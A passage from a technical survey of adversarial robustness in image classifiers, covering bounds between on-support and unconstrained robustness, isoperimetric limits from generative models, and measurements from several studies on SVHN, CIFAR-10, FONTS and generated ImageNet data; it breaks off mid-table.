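The bound is still somewhat pessimistic, since it allows both points to lie off the support when one of them lies on it. Another inequality of Federer's, which limits the angle at the projected point, gives a sharper result. Let p again be the projection of the perturbed input x′, and write h for the distance from x′ to p, d for the distance from x to p and s for the distance from x to x′. Federer's inequality is

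(x′ − p) · (p − x) ≥ −d²h / 2τ.

Expanding the square of x′ − x = (x′ − p) + (p − x) then gives

s² ≥ h² + d²(1 − h/τ).

The attacker needs d to be at least r_in and may choose h. The right-hand side is smallest at h = r_in²/2τ, which leads to

r_unc ≥ r_in · √(1 − r_in²/4τ²) when r_in ≤ √2 · τ.

For larger r_in, the same calculation gives r_unc ≥ τ, and once r_in exceeds 2τ, the original bound of r_in/2 is stronger. On the unit circle the result is exact in every row of the table, so no bound that depends only on r_in and τ can improve on it for r_in up to 2τ.

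These refinements help mainly where the label changes partway along a smooth, connected piece of the support. A curve with a sharp bend has reach zero, because some points arbitrarily close to the bend have two nearest points on the curve. Many generators are ReLU networks, whose ranges consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and a crease also makes the reach zero. The refinements don't help when each piece of the support has a single label either. The reach τ is at most half the smallest distance between two pieces, so r_in is at least 2τ and the bound of r_in/2 is already as good.

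### What errors cost

The proof assumes that the search finds the nearest output of g and that the original input lies in the range of g. Neither assumption will hold exactly in practice, but the triangle inequality also shows how much the guarantee weakens when they fail by a known amount.

Suppose first that the search returns a point whose distance from the input exceeds the minimum by up to t. The second step of the proof becomes ‖x′ − p‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + t, and the conclusion becomes

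r_unc ≥ (r_in − t)/2.

An imperfect search can also replace an unperturbed input x with another output up to t away, so f̃ is guaranteed to give the same label as f only where r_in is greater than t. Inputs close to a change of label can lose their original label even without an attack, so f̃ may not keep f's accuracy on the data.

Now let the search be perfect, but let the real input x lie up to η from the generator's range, with projection p₀. The label to protect is f(p₀), so the relevant in-distribution robustness is the one at p₀. Suppose a perturbation of length s changes the label, and the perturbed input x′ has projection p. Since x′ is at most s + η from p₀, it is at most that far from p as well. The two projections are then at most 2(s + η) apart, and they must be at least r_in(p₀) apart, so

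r_unc(x) ≥ r_in(p₀)/2 − η.

Both losses can occur in full. With support points at 0 and 2, an input at η is 1 − η from the midpoint, and a search that may err by t can return 2 for an input at 1 − t/2. If both errors occur together, r_unc is at least r_in/2 − η − t, where r_in is measured at the point the search returns for the unperturbed input.

One can use these formulas to check whether a generator is accurate enough to be useful. A guarantee of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, the limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, requires r_in to be at least 1 if the generator is perfect, and at least 1.8 if photographs typically lie 0.4 from the generator's range. If they lie farther than r_in/2 from the range, there is no guarantee.

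However, the term η does not account for accuracy, and the harm to accuracy can be much larger than η. In the earlier example in the plane with M = 1,000, a slightly faulty generator might produce the line x2 = 0.001 instead of the axis. Every real input would be within 0.001 of the generator's range. But f equals sign(x1 + 1) on that line, so the rebuilt classifier f̃ would change label at x1 = −1 instead of 0, and would be robust around the wrong boundary. This happens because f has to label points just off the true support, where training did not constrain its labels.

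A more accurate generator makes this less likely but does not rule it out. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) contains a lemma for two manifolds whose reach is bounded from below. If every point of each manifold lies close to the other, then projecting a nearby input onto either one gives almost the same point. However, f can still give the two projections different labels, so accuracy carries over from the true support to the learned one only if f is also stable across the small distance between them.

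### The conditions behind the guarantee

The construction converts in-distribution robustness into unconstrained robustness but creates none of its own, so it helps only if f already has a large r_in. Wherever f changes its label within a connected support, inputs near the change have a small r_in, and a guarantee of half that value gives little protection. One reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues also questioned what r_in measures. A generator of faces can blend the latent vectors of two people, and a classifier could reasonably assign the resulting face to either of them. The reviewer doubted that robustness on such images was fully relevant in practice, since they do not belong to the real distribution of faces. This objection does not affect the theorem, but it means that a small r_in may reflect the generator more than the classifier. Another reviewer wanted a test of whether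 the modification helps a state-of-the-art classifier, since the paper's experiments measure ordinary trained networks and not their rebuilt versions.

The projection must also use the norm that limits the attacker. Suppose the projection minimises Euclidean distance while the attacker's limit is in the maximum norm. In m dimensions, a vector's Euclidean length can be √m times its maximum norm, and the proof then yields only

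r_unc ≥ r_in / (1 + √m),

with both robustness values in the maximum norm. For CIFAR-10 this is about r_in/56. The true loss can be nearly that bad. If the data lie on a straight line whose direction has about half its squared length in one coordinate and the rest spread evenly over the other 3,071, r_unc is about r_in/28. With the Euclidean norm throughout, the same line would lose nothing.

It is usually better to stay with the Euclidean norm and convert the attacker's limit. The 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, so a Euclidean r_in of 3.48 is enough to withstand them all. That is demanding, at seven times the Euclidean limit on the leaderboard.

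Because both measures track changes of label rather than errors, the guarantee also applies to inputs that f misclassifies. If f labels a photograph of a ship as a frog, f̃ also labels it as a frog under every perturbation shorter than r_in/2.

A different construction shows how much depends on this choice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, count an attack as successful when the altered image gets a wrong label, not merely a new one. From a classifier f they build another that repeats f's mistakes on the support and gives the true label everywhere else. Off the support it makes no mistakes, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving the support, and the share of inputs open to attack equals the in-distribution share for f. (Their in-distribution definition searches only the manifold of the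 input's own class, so the equality also requires that mistakes on other classes' manifolds be out of range.)

The result of Zhang and colleagues has no factor of two. In the two-point example, a perturbed input that crosses the midpoint may truly belong to the other class, in which case its new label is correct and the attack has failed. But building this classifier requires knowing the true label of every point off the support, including those that look like static. Zhang and colleagues use it only to show that, among classifiers with at least a given error rate, the best achievable robustness is the same with and without the restriction to the support. The nearest-neighbour rule needs only f and g, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of two.

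Perturbations longer than r_in/2 may or may not succeed, but some perturbation of about length r_in always does, because r_unc never exceeds r_in. A classifier that is allowed to refuse to label inputs far from the support can resist some perturbations between these two lengths, since an input midway between two classes is far from both.

The last condition is that a nearest output exists and that the search finds it. If a generator's outputs fill the open interval from −1 to 1, the input 2 has no nearest output, because some other output is always slightly closer. But a search that stops within t of the smallest possible distance still gives the guarantee (r_in − t)/2, and t can be as small as one likes. The proof also allows ties. At the centre of the circle, every point on it is equally near, and the proof works for whichever one the search picks.

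Finding the nearest output is harder. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Keles and Hegde, 2023) proves this by encoding a logic puzzle in a ReLU generator. Each latent coordinate is 1 or −1, marking a statement as true or false. For each condition of the puzzle, one neuron outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails, and the network adds up these outputs. The target 0 is in the generator's range only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra layers extend the argument to latent vectors of arbitrary real numbers. If a standard conjecture about such puzzles is right, no algorithm can decide in general whether an input is in the range much faster than by trying all 2ⁿ combinations of 1 and −1 for the n latent coordinates. Under a slightly weaker conjecture, even deciding whether the range comes within a given Euclidean distance of the input takes exponential time.

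These are worst cases that use generators encoding logic puzzles, which generators are not trained to do in practice. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves a similar hardness result but also gives moderate conditions under which an algorithm recovers the latent vector in polynomial time with high probability. But for a typical trained generator, gradient descent is not guaranteed to end near the true minimum. We know the distance the search reached but not the minimum distance, so t is unknown. Measuring t on ordinary test images would not be enough, because an attacker can look for inputs on which the search does badly.

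This difficulty does not affect the purpose for which Fawzi and colleagues introduced the construction, because that purpose only requires f̃ to exist. They wanted upper limits on robustness that hold for every classifier, and they used f̃ to show that the lowest such limits on r_in and r_unc differ by at most a factor of two. Any limit on r_in is also a limit on r_unc, because r_unc is never larger. Conversely, a limit B on the unconstrained robustness of every classifier applies to f̃, so r_in is at most 2B for every f.

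## Limits that hold for every classifier

The nearest-neighbour construction helps only where r_in is large. Fawzi and colleagues prove an upper limit on r_in for data from a smooth generator with a Gaussian latent space. The limit applies to every way of dividing the inputs into classes, including the correct one.

### Most latent vectors lie near a boundary

The proof relies on a property of the Gaussian distribution. Take any set A of latent vectors, and let A_t contain every vector within Euclidean distance t of A. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is at most a. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is

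if P(A) = Φ(a), then P(A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t).

Among all sets with a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it is enlarged. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all vectors whose first coordinate is at most a. Enlarging this half-space by t moves the boundary to a + t, so its probability becomes exactly Φ(a + t).

If A has probability one half, then a = 0, and at least 97.7% of latent vectors lie within distance 2 of A. This holds in any number of dimensions d, but the typical length of a latent vector grows like √d. It is about 10 for d = 100 and 100 for d = 10,000, so a step of 2 becomes shorter relative to a typical latent vector.

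### From latent vectors to inputs

To carry this result over to images, we need to know how far an image can move when its latent vector moves by t. A modulus of continuity is an increasing function ω such that

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖₂) for all z and z′.

If g never stretches distances by more than a factor L, we can take ω(t) = L · t, and g is called Lipschitz with constant L.

Now fix a classifier f and a perturbation size η, and let t = ω⁻¹(η), the latent distance at which ω reaches η.

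1. For a class i, let A be the set of latent vectors whose images f does not put in class i. Choose a_i so that P(A) = Φ(a_i).
2. Suppose z belongs to class i and lies within t of A. Then some z′ in A has an image at most ω(t) = η away from g(z), with a different label. So r_in at g(z) is at most η.
3. The enlarged set A_t consists of A and exactly these vectors z. Its probability is at least Φ(a_i + t), so the vectors z have a probability of at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).
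4. The classes do not overlap, so these probabilities add up.

The result is Theorem 1 of the paper:

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i)].

For equally common classes, the theorem guarantees that at least the following shares of inputs have an r_in of at most ω(t).

| t | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| 1 | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 2 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.98% |

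If no class contains more than half the data, a simpler formula follows:

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

For a generator with Lipschitz constant L and η = 2L, the right-hand side is 83%, so at least 83% of inputs have an r_in of at most 2L, whatever the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues compare this bound with the typical norm of an input, after rescaling so that this norm equals the typical norm of a latent vector, about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of size 2L is a fifth of the typical norm when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000.

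The limit is therefore strict only if L is much smaller than √d. It also cannot be arbitrarily strict. In the Euclidean norm, the root-mean-square distance of the images from their average is at most L√d, so 2L is at least 2/√d times that distance.

For five or more equally common classes, the paper gives another explicit formula (its equation 4), but the last exponent contains η where Lemma 2 of the same paper gives ω⁻¹(η). With t = ω⁻¹(η), the correct version is

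P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2 − t · √(log(K²/(4π log K)))).

The error in the printed formula matters when L is far from 1. Zhang and colleagues estimate L = 27 for a generator of handwritten digits. With ten classes and η = 3, the printed formula gives 96% as the share of inputs with an r_in of at most 3. The corrected formula gives a negative number, which is uninformative. Both formulas simplify the sum in Theorem 1, which gives 18%.

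Setting ω(t) = t in the theorem gives a limit on latent robustness, r_Z, that requires no assumption about smoothness. With ten equal classes, at least a quarter of inputs have an r_Z of at most 0.16, which is 1.6% of the typical length of a latent vector when d = 100.

For distances between images, Fawzi and colleagues had to estimate ω from trained generators. They sampled latent vectors and used gradient descent to look for the most different image nearby. Their estimates imply that, for a quarter of inputs, r_in is at most 10% of the typical image norm on CIFAR-10 and at most 36% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The search can miss the largest difference, so the true limits may be looser.

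A similar argument shows that different classifiers share adversarial perturbations. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 5% of generated inputs and neither assigns any single label to more than 45% of them. Then at least 73% of these inputs each have a perturbation of length at most 2L that changes both classifiers' labels.

### The shape of the most robust classes

For two equal classes, a classifier can reach the limit exactly. Let f label an image by the sign of the first latent coordinate z₁, and suppose ω gives the actual distances between images, not just an upper bound. Then r_in is at most ω(t) exactly when z₁ lies between −t and t, and the table gives the probability of this. The boundary is flat in the latent space, though it may be strongly curved in image space. With three or more classes, no classifier reaches the limit exactly, because every class would have to be a half-space,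 and a space cannot be divided into more than two half-spaces.

A checkerboard classifier, which divides the latent space into cubes with sides of length 1 and gives neighbouring cubes opposite labels, is far less robust than one with a flat boundary. Each class still has half the probability, but in many dimensions almost every vector is close to some face of its cube. Fawzi and colleagues show that at least 1 − (1 − t)^d of the vectors lie within t of the other class, for t up to one half. With d = 100, at least half the vectors lie within 0.007 of the other class, compared with 0.67 for the flat boundary. Two classifiers with equally large classes can therefore differ a hundredfold in latent robustness. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier should have linear boundaries in the latent space and avoid scattering a class over many separate regions.

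### Leaving the support

Theorem 1 also limits r_unc. Because of the nearest-neighbour construction, no limit that holds for every classifier can be more than twice as strict for r_unc as for r_in, even though an unconstrained attacker can use thousands of extra directions.

Theorem 4 covers generators that only approximate the true distribution. It measures the error by the 1-Wasserstein distance δ, the smallest average distance over which one must move the true inputs to turn their distribution into the generated one. If ω is concave, the average r_unc over true inputs satisfies

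E[r_unc] ≤ ω(Σ_i [φ(a_i) − a_i · Φ(−a_i)]) + δ,

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. The sum is an upper limit on the average r_Z. It equals 0.80 for two equal classes, 0.47 for ten and 0.28 for a thousand.

The proof pairs each true input x with a generated input x′ so that the average distance within a pair is δ. If f labels x and x′ differently, x′ is an adversarial example for x. If f gives them the same label, the nearest generated input that f labels differently from x′ is also an adversarial example for x, at a distance of at most ‖x − x′‖ + r_in(x′). Averaging over the pairs gives the theorem. The theorem limits r_unc and not r_in because the adversarial example may lie outside the true support.

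The error δ is at least the average distance from a true input to the generator's range. If photographs lie 0.4 from the range on average, Theorem 4 cannot give a limit below 0.4, however smooth the generator is.

### Limits from other assumptions about the data

Several other proofs use the same idea, that almost every input is close to any set of moderate probability. Most start from the inputs a classifier gets wrong and show that typical inputs lie near a misclassified one.

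Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, assume that the data lie uniformly on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, one for each class. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The errors are farthest from typical points when they form a cap around one pole, but in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the sphere's area reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the area lies. For n = 500 and 1% error, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The errors lie on the sphere, so the limit applies to in-distribution perturbations.

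Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similarly strict limit could hold for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and marked the 1% of images most extreme in that direction as errors. The average distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary network with a similar error rate. Any limit for MNIST that depends only on the error rate must therefore allow an average distance of at least 6.59 at 1% error. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be placed farther away.

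Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, replace the sphere with any "concentrated" distribution. They define α(b) as the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b₁), more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. If half or more lay farther away, every error would be farther than b₁ from that half, so the error rate could be at most α(b₁). It follows that at most α(b₂) of all inputs lie farther than b₁ + b₂ from the nearest error.

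One example from Mahloujifar and colleagues is data with independent coordinates, where distance is the number of coordinates changed. If there are 10,000 coordinates and the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, changing about 300 coordinates is enough to turn 99% of inputs into errors. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the researchers leave open whether natural images are concentrated.

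*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) assumes that each class satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This inequality bounds how far probability must move to turn the class's distribution into another, based on the relative entropy between the two and a noise level σ. Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of Lipschitz generators all satisfy it. For a classifier with error rate e on a class, the critical perturbation size along the support is σ · √(2 log(1/e)). Robust accuracy falls rapidly beyond this size and is at most e at twice this size, which is about 6σ for a classifier with 1% error.

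Dohmatob presents the spheres and the smooth generator as special cases. Their assumptions about the data are special cases of Dohmatob's, but Theorem 1 still applies when the classifier makes no errors, where Dohmatob's limit disappears.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also covers perfect classifiers. It assumes that the inputs fill the unit cube [0, 1]^n and that no class has a probability density above some bound U. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct a misprint in the theorem. In the corrected version, if the classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class, then the share of that class that is misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of another label is at least

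1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

For uniformly distributed data, U = 1, and the share is 99.3% at ε = 1. This distance is small by comparison with the typical distance between two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, which is about 23. The theorem does not apply to data on a thin support, because such data have no bounded density. The method also gives much weaker results in the maximum norm.

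### Ambiguous images and separate generators

The reviewer of Fawzi and colleagues' paper who doubted the relevance of blended faces raised the same objection to Theorem 1. Any classifier has to switch labels somewhere among the blends, and images near the switch count as vulnerable under the theorem. The reviewer compared the theorem's limit to the unavoidable error rate when two classes overlap, and considered it unrelated to the sensitivity of networks trained on well-separated classes.

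The reviewer's further point, that a Gaussian makes the blends even more likely than the original faces, is right about the density but misleading about samples. Two random latent vectors of length 10 have a midpoint of length about 7, and in 100 dimensions a random vector is almost never that short. The objection doesn't depend on this point, because the isoperimetric inequality already implies that most latent vectors are near some boundary.

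Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that conditional generators, which use a different function for each class, are not smooth in the required sense. If the images of different classes are at least c apart, crossing a class boundary in the latent space moves the image by at least c, however short the latent step. So ω(t) is at least c for every positive t, and Theorem 1 gives no information about perturbations shorter than c. Fawzi and colleagues also infer from the theorem that if human vision withstands small perturbations, a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space cannot be a correct model of natural images.

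Zhang and colleagues derive a limit for conditional generators. They apply the isoperimetric inequality within each class, starting from the images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's error rate is at least α in every class and each class's generator has a local Lipschitz constant of at most L, then robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is at most

1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

plus a small allowance for latent vectors around which the generator is steeper than L. With α = 5% and ε = L, the limit is 74%.

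They estimated the constants by sampling latent vectors around random starting points. For the digits 0 to 4, the constants lay between about 8 and 10, compared with 27 for a single generator of all digits. With an error rate of 1.5%, the resulting limit on robust accuracy for generated digits falls only from 98.2% at ε = 1 to 97.2% at ε = 3. For ten classes of generated ImageNet pictures and an error rate of 15%, it falls from 83.5% to 80.0%. Trained classifiers remain far below these limits at the larger perturbation sizes. The sampling tends to underestimate the constants, so the true limits are probably higher.

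Zhang and colleagues call the limit of Fawzi and colleagues vacuous for the single generator of digits at these perturbation sizes. The simplified formulas are vacuous there, but the full sum in Theorem 1 still shows that, if the ten classes are equally common, no classifier can keep its label on more than 82% of that generator's images at ε = 3. Part of the difference between 82% and 97.2% arises because one limit is on changed labels and the other is on wrong ones. The rest fits the reviewer's objection, since the single generator lets one digit fade into another, whereas separate generators need not produce anything in between. With separate generators, the limit also rises to 100% as the error rate goes to zero, so the theorem does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

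### What higher resolution adds

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption of bounded density on photos of vegetable seeds, photos of food and AI-generated images. For each class, they made at least 30,000 altered copies of its images and computed the volume of a box around them, with its sides aligned to the main directions of variation. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For the seeds, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the share of the cube of possible inputs that the classes occupy shrinks at least exponentially as n grows.

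A class confined to such a box must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere. The limit for the cube then becomes informative only when the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π. With λ = 0.80, colour values must typically change by about half their range, whereas actual attacks typically change them by 1% or less. A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are confined to such small volumes, as Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023, but the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally intractable to check for real images.

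The same study trained four architectures, with and without defences, at resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Attacks became easier at higher resolution, which does not follow from the limit. For the most robust model at each resolution, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of correctly labelled images fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for generated images.

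These figures are averages per colour value, and the larger images have 39 times as many values. The Euclidean length of the perturbations therefore rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, while that of the images rose by a factor of about 6. So r_unc fell relative to the length of the images, but not in absolute terms.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether adversarial examples are caused by high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the architecture of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain them in practice. Another possible cause is the weight that training leaves in directions off the data. This weight varies from network to network and is not a limit on every classifier.

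## The gap measured in trained networks, and what training within the distribution does to it

The limits in the previous section hold for every classifier, but trained networks stay well below them, so the gap between r_in and r_unc in practice has to be measured. Fawzi and colleagues measured both for six networks in 2018.

### Six networks from 2018

Three networks classified house numbers from SVHN, enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, and three classified CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, the researchers trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, with a 100-dimensional latent space. They used the set of images it could generate as the support of the data distribution. They measured both distances on generated images, using DeepFool to find perturbations. This attack approximates the classifier with a linear one, steps to the approximation's nearest boundary, and repeats until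 the label changes.

The table lists the 25th percentile of each distance, divided by the typical length of an image, so a quarter of the images have a distance no larger than the one shown. The last column is r_in divided by r_unc.

| Network | Error rate | r_in | r_unc | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
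| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

The last column gives ratios of percentiles. The images near the 25th percentile of r_in may not be the same as those near the 25th percentile of r_unc, so these ratios may differ from the ratio for a typical image.

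Almost all the variation in the table is in r_unc. From LeNet to ResNet-101 it more than triples, while r_in stays about the same. Adversarial training multiplied the Wide ResNet's r_unc by 10, but its r_in by only 1.4 and its latent robustness, r_Z, by only 1.2. One would expect this if accurate networks label the support of the distribution in mostly the same way but differ in how they label the space around it.

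Fawzi and colleagues interpreted the SVHN figures differently. They noted that the ratio approaches 2 as the classifier becomes more complex, and connected this with their theorem because the nearest-neighbour construction also tends to produce a more complex classifier. But the theorem applies to the classifier rebuilt by that construction, whose ratio lies between 1 and 2. It doesn't set an upper limit on the ratio of an ordinary trained network or explain why that ratio would settle at 2.

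The CIFAR-10 figures do not fit this reading either. The Wide ResNet is deeper and more accurate than the VGG network, but its ratio is higher. The network with a ratio of 4 is another Wide ResNet that differs mainly in its training, so complexity can hardly explain the drop from 30.

The theorem guarantees that the rebuilt Wide ResNet would have a 25th percentile of r_unc of at least 0.30% if the search for the nearest generated image were perfect. That is about fifteen times the measured value and more than adversarial training achieved. For ResNet-101 on SVHN, the guarantee would be 1.55%, barely above the network's current 1.4%.

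This calculation assumes that the measured r_in is accurate, which is risky. Attacks give only upper bounds on both distances, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

Searching for r_in is harder than searching for r_unc because the search has to pass through the generator. An attack that looks for a short latent change may also miss the shortest change in the image. The measurements therefore probably overstate r_in more than they overstate r_unc, which makes the gap look wider than it is. For the adversarially trained network, they could instead overstate r_unc more and make the gap look narrower, since attacks that work well on ordinary networks can miss short perturbations of networks trained to resist them.

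### Measurements on known and approximate supports

The classifiers in these experiments learned from real photographs, but the distances came from a generator's imitations of them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training their classifiers on generated images. They produced digits with a conditional generator trained on MNIST, and used BigGAN to produce pictures from ten ImageNet classes, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They used some form of robust training for all their classifiers.

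The next table shows how TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness, performed against Euclidean perturbations in any direction.

| Generated data | Unaltered | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet pictures | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

When the attack had to stay within the generator's range, robust accuracy was much higher in every setting and closer to the theoretical limit, especially for the pictures. If the free attack succeeds on an image but the restricted one fails, the image's r_unc is within the perturbation limit and, provided the restricted search was thorough, there is no in-distribution error that close. This was true of many images even after robust training, which agrees with the ratio of 4 for the adversarially trained Wide ResNet.

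An ordinary attack can shrink a perturbation that exceeds the limit, but the restricted search can't do this directly because it moves the latent vector while the limit applies to the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimised a weighted sum of the distance between the images and a loss that falls as the classifier is fooled. They chose the weight for each image by binary search and counted only adversarial examples within the limit. They warn that a poor starting point can trap the search, in which case the image is counted as robust. Their attack also uses only the generator of the input's own class, whereas r_in allows any point of the support. Trapped searches and the restriction to one class both raise the measured in-distribution robustness, so the gap in terms of r_in is probably smaller than the one they report.

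A third measurement, from *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, replaces the generator with a flat patch that approximates the support near each image. The paper compares three versions of a gradient attack: one free to move in any direction, one confined to the patch and one confined to the directions perpendicular to it. Perturbations confined to the patch had to be 3.6 times as long as those of the free attack on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Perpendicular perturbations had to be only 1% to 3% longer than those of the free attack.

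The small cost of staying off the patch might look like separate evidence that adversarial examples leave the data, but it follows almost entirely from the other figures. If the classifier is roughly linear near the image, the three distances satisfy

1/r_free² = 1/r_on² + 1/r_off².

With the measured ratios for r_on, this formula predicts that the perpendicular attack needs perturbations 4%, 1% and 2% longer than the free one. The measured values are 3%, 1% and 2%.

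The ratio of 6.2 should also be compared with the ratio expected by chance. If the boundary were randomly oriented relative to a patch of k dimensions, the typical ratio would be about √(m/k), where m is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this gives 6.2 when k is about 80, so the measurement is evidence that the boundary is tilted towards the data only if the patch has more than about 80 dimensions. Either way, r_unc is much smaller than the distance along the patch. That distance only approximates r_in, because a flat patch matches a curved support less closely as the perturbation grows.

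### The direction in which adversarial examples leave the support

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset called FONTS, whose support they knew exactly, so that they could check the direction of adversarial perturbations on it. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter. A known, differentiable formula generates every image, so gradient descent can search the support directly. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the network classified as male or female).

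Their ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. It took up to 40 gradient steps from each of five random starting points and stopped when the label changed. For each adversarial letter in FONTS, the researchers then searched for the nearest point of the support with the same letter and typeface. The search almost always led back to the original image, so the distance to the support nearly equalled the length of the perturbation, as it would if the perturbation left the support at a right angle. The result was similar on EMNIST, where they approximated the support by a flat patch through 50 neighbouring images.

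Dimension alone would account for much of the near-right angle between the perturbations and the support. With the letter and typeface fixed, only six numbers describe a FONTS image of 784 pixels. Removing the part of a small random perturbation that lies along the support would leave about 99.6% of its length, or about 97% for the patch on EMNIST. The near-right angle shows that the adversarial images are off the support, but does little to explain how the attack chooses among the many directions off it.

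The result also does not show that projection would restore the correct label. The search was given the letter in advance, so it could not return a different one. A defence would not have the letter and would have to search all the letters and typefaces.

The paper's appendix gives a better reason for the right angle. Near a typical image, a well-trained network's loss is close to zero everywhere on the support. If the loss is constant along the support, its gradient is perpendicular to the support, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the support immediately. The argument is exact only for a perfectly constant loss, but it also suggests why training on the support might do little to improve r_unc. Such training flattens the loss along the support, where it is already nearly flat, and doesn't constrain its slope in other directions.

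### Training on perturbations within the distribution

Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training. For each training image, they searched near its latent vector for the variant on which the network did worst, and trained the network on that variant with the original label. They repeated this with training sets of 250 to 40,000 images, averaging the results over five networks at each size.

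The method lowered the test error, and how much depended on the quality of the generator:

- On FONTS with the exact support, the error fell considerably, most of all when there were few training images. A learned generator for each letter kept most of the benefit.
- On EMNIST, the benefit was smaller but still significant.
- On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the generators were poorer imitations, it diminished.

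Training on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST recovered the benefit without a generator when the attack used the worst shift, shear, scaling and rotation of each image. This worked better than applying the same kinds of change at random.

Using one generator for all classes removed the benefit. The latent search then crossed from one character into another too often, and the network learned to give the new character the old label. Test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than after normal training. This result is relevant to any attempt to raise r_in by training, because r_in counts every change of label on the support, including the correct ones.

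On-manifold adversarial training did not improve robustness to ordinary attacks. The success rate of these attacks hardly changed as test error fell, whether the error fell because of more data or on-manifold training. Only training on ordinary adversarial examples reduced the success rate. For fully connected networks trained without those examples, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, whatever the test error.

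A success rate near 100% could hide a modest improvement. If on-manifold training had doubled r_unc from 0.05 to 0.1 in the maximum norm, an attack with a limit of 0.3 would still have succeeded. Two further results make a hidden improvement less likely. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion. They reached it again with two Euclidean attacks that succeeded less often, which would have made an improvement easier to detect.

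Networks trained on both kinds of adversarial example had lower test error than networks given ordinary adversarial training, but were somewhat less robust. More data also improved accuracy. With roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, an adversarially trained network matched the accuracy of a normally trained one.

#### Photographs with a known support

Photographs are more complex than images of letters and clothing, and their support is unknown. To build a dataset with a known support, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained a StyleGAN on pictures from ten broad ImageNet categories. For each of 76,680 photographs, they searched for the closest image the generator could produce. They used these generated images, with the original labels, as their dataset, so every image in it lies exactly in the generator's range.

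The experiment used several networks with the same design but different training. Ordinary adversarial training let each colour value change by up to 4/255, and on-manifold training let each coordinate of the latent vector change by up to 0.02. Dual-manifold training added the two losses together. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images and under a 50-step attack of each kind.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent vectors |
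|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
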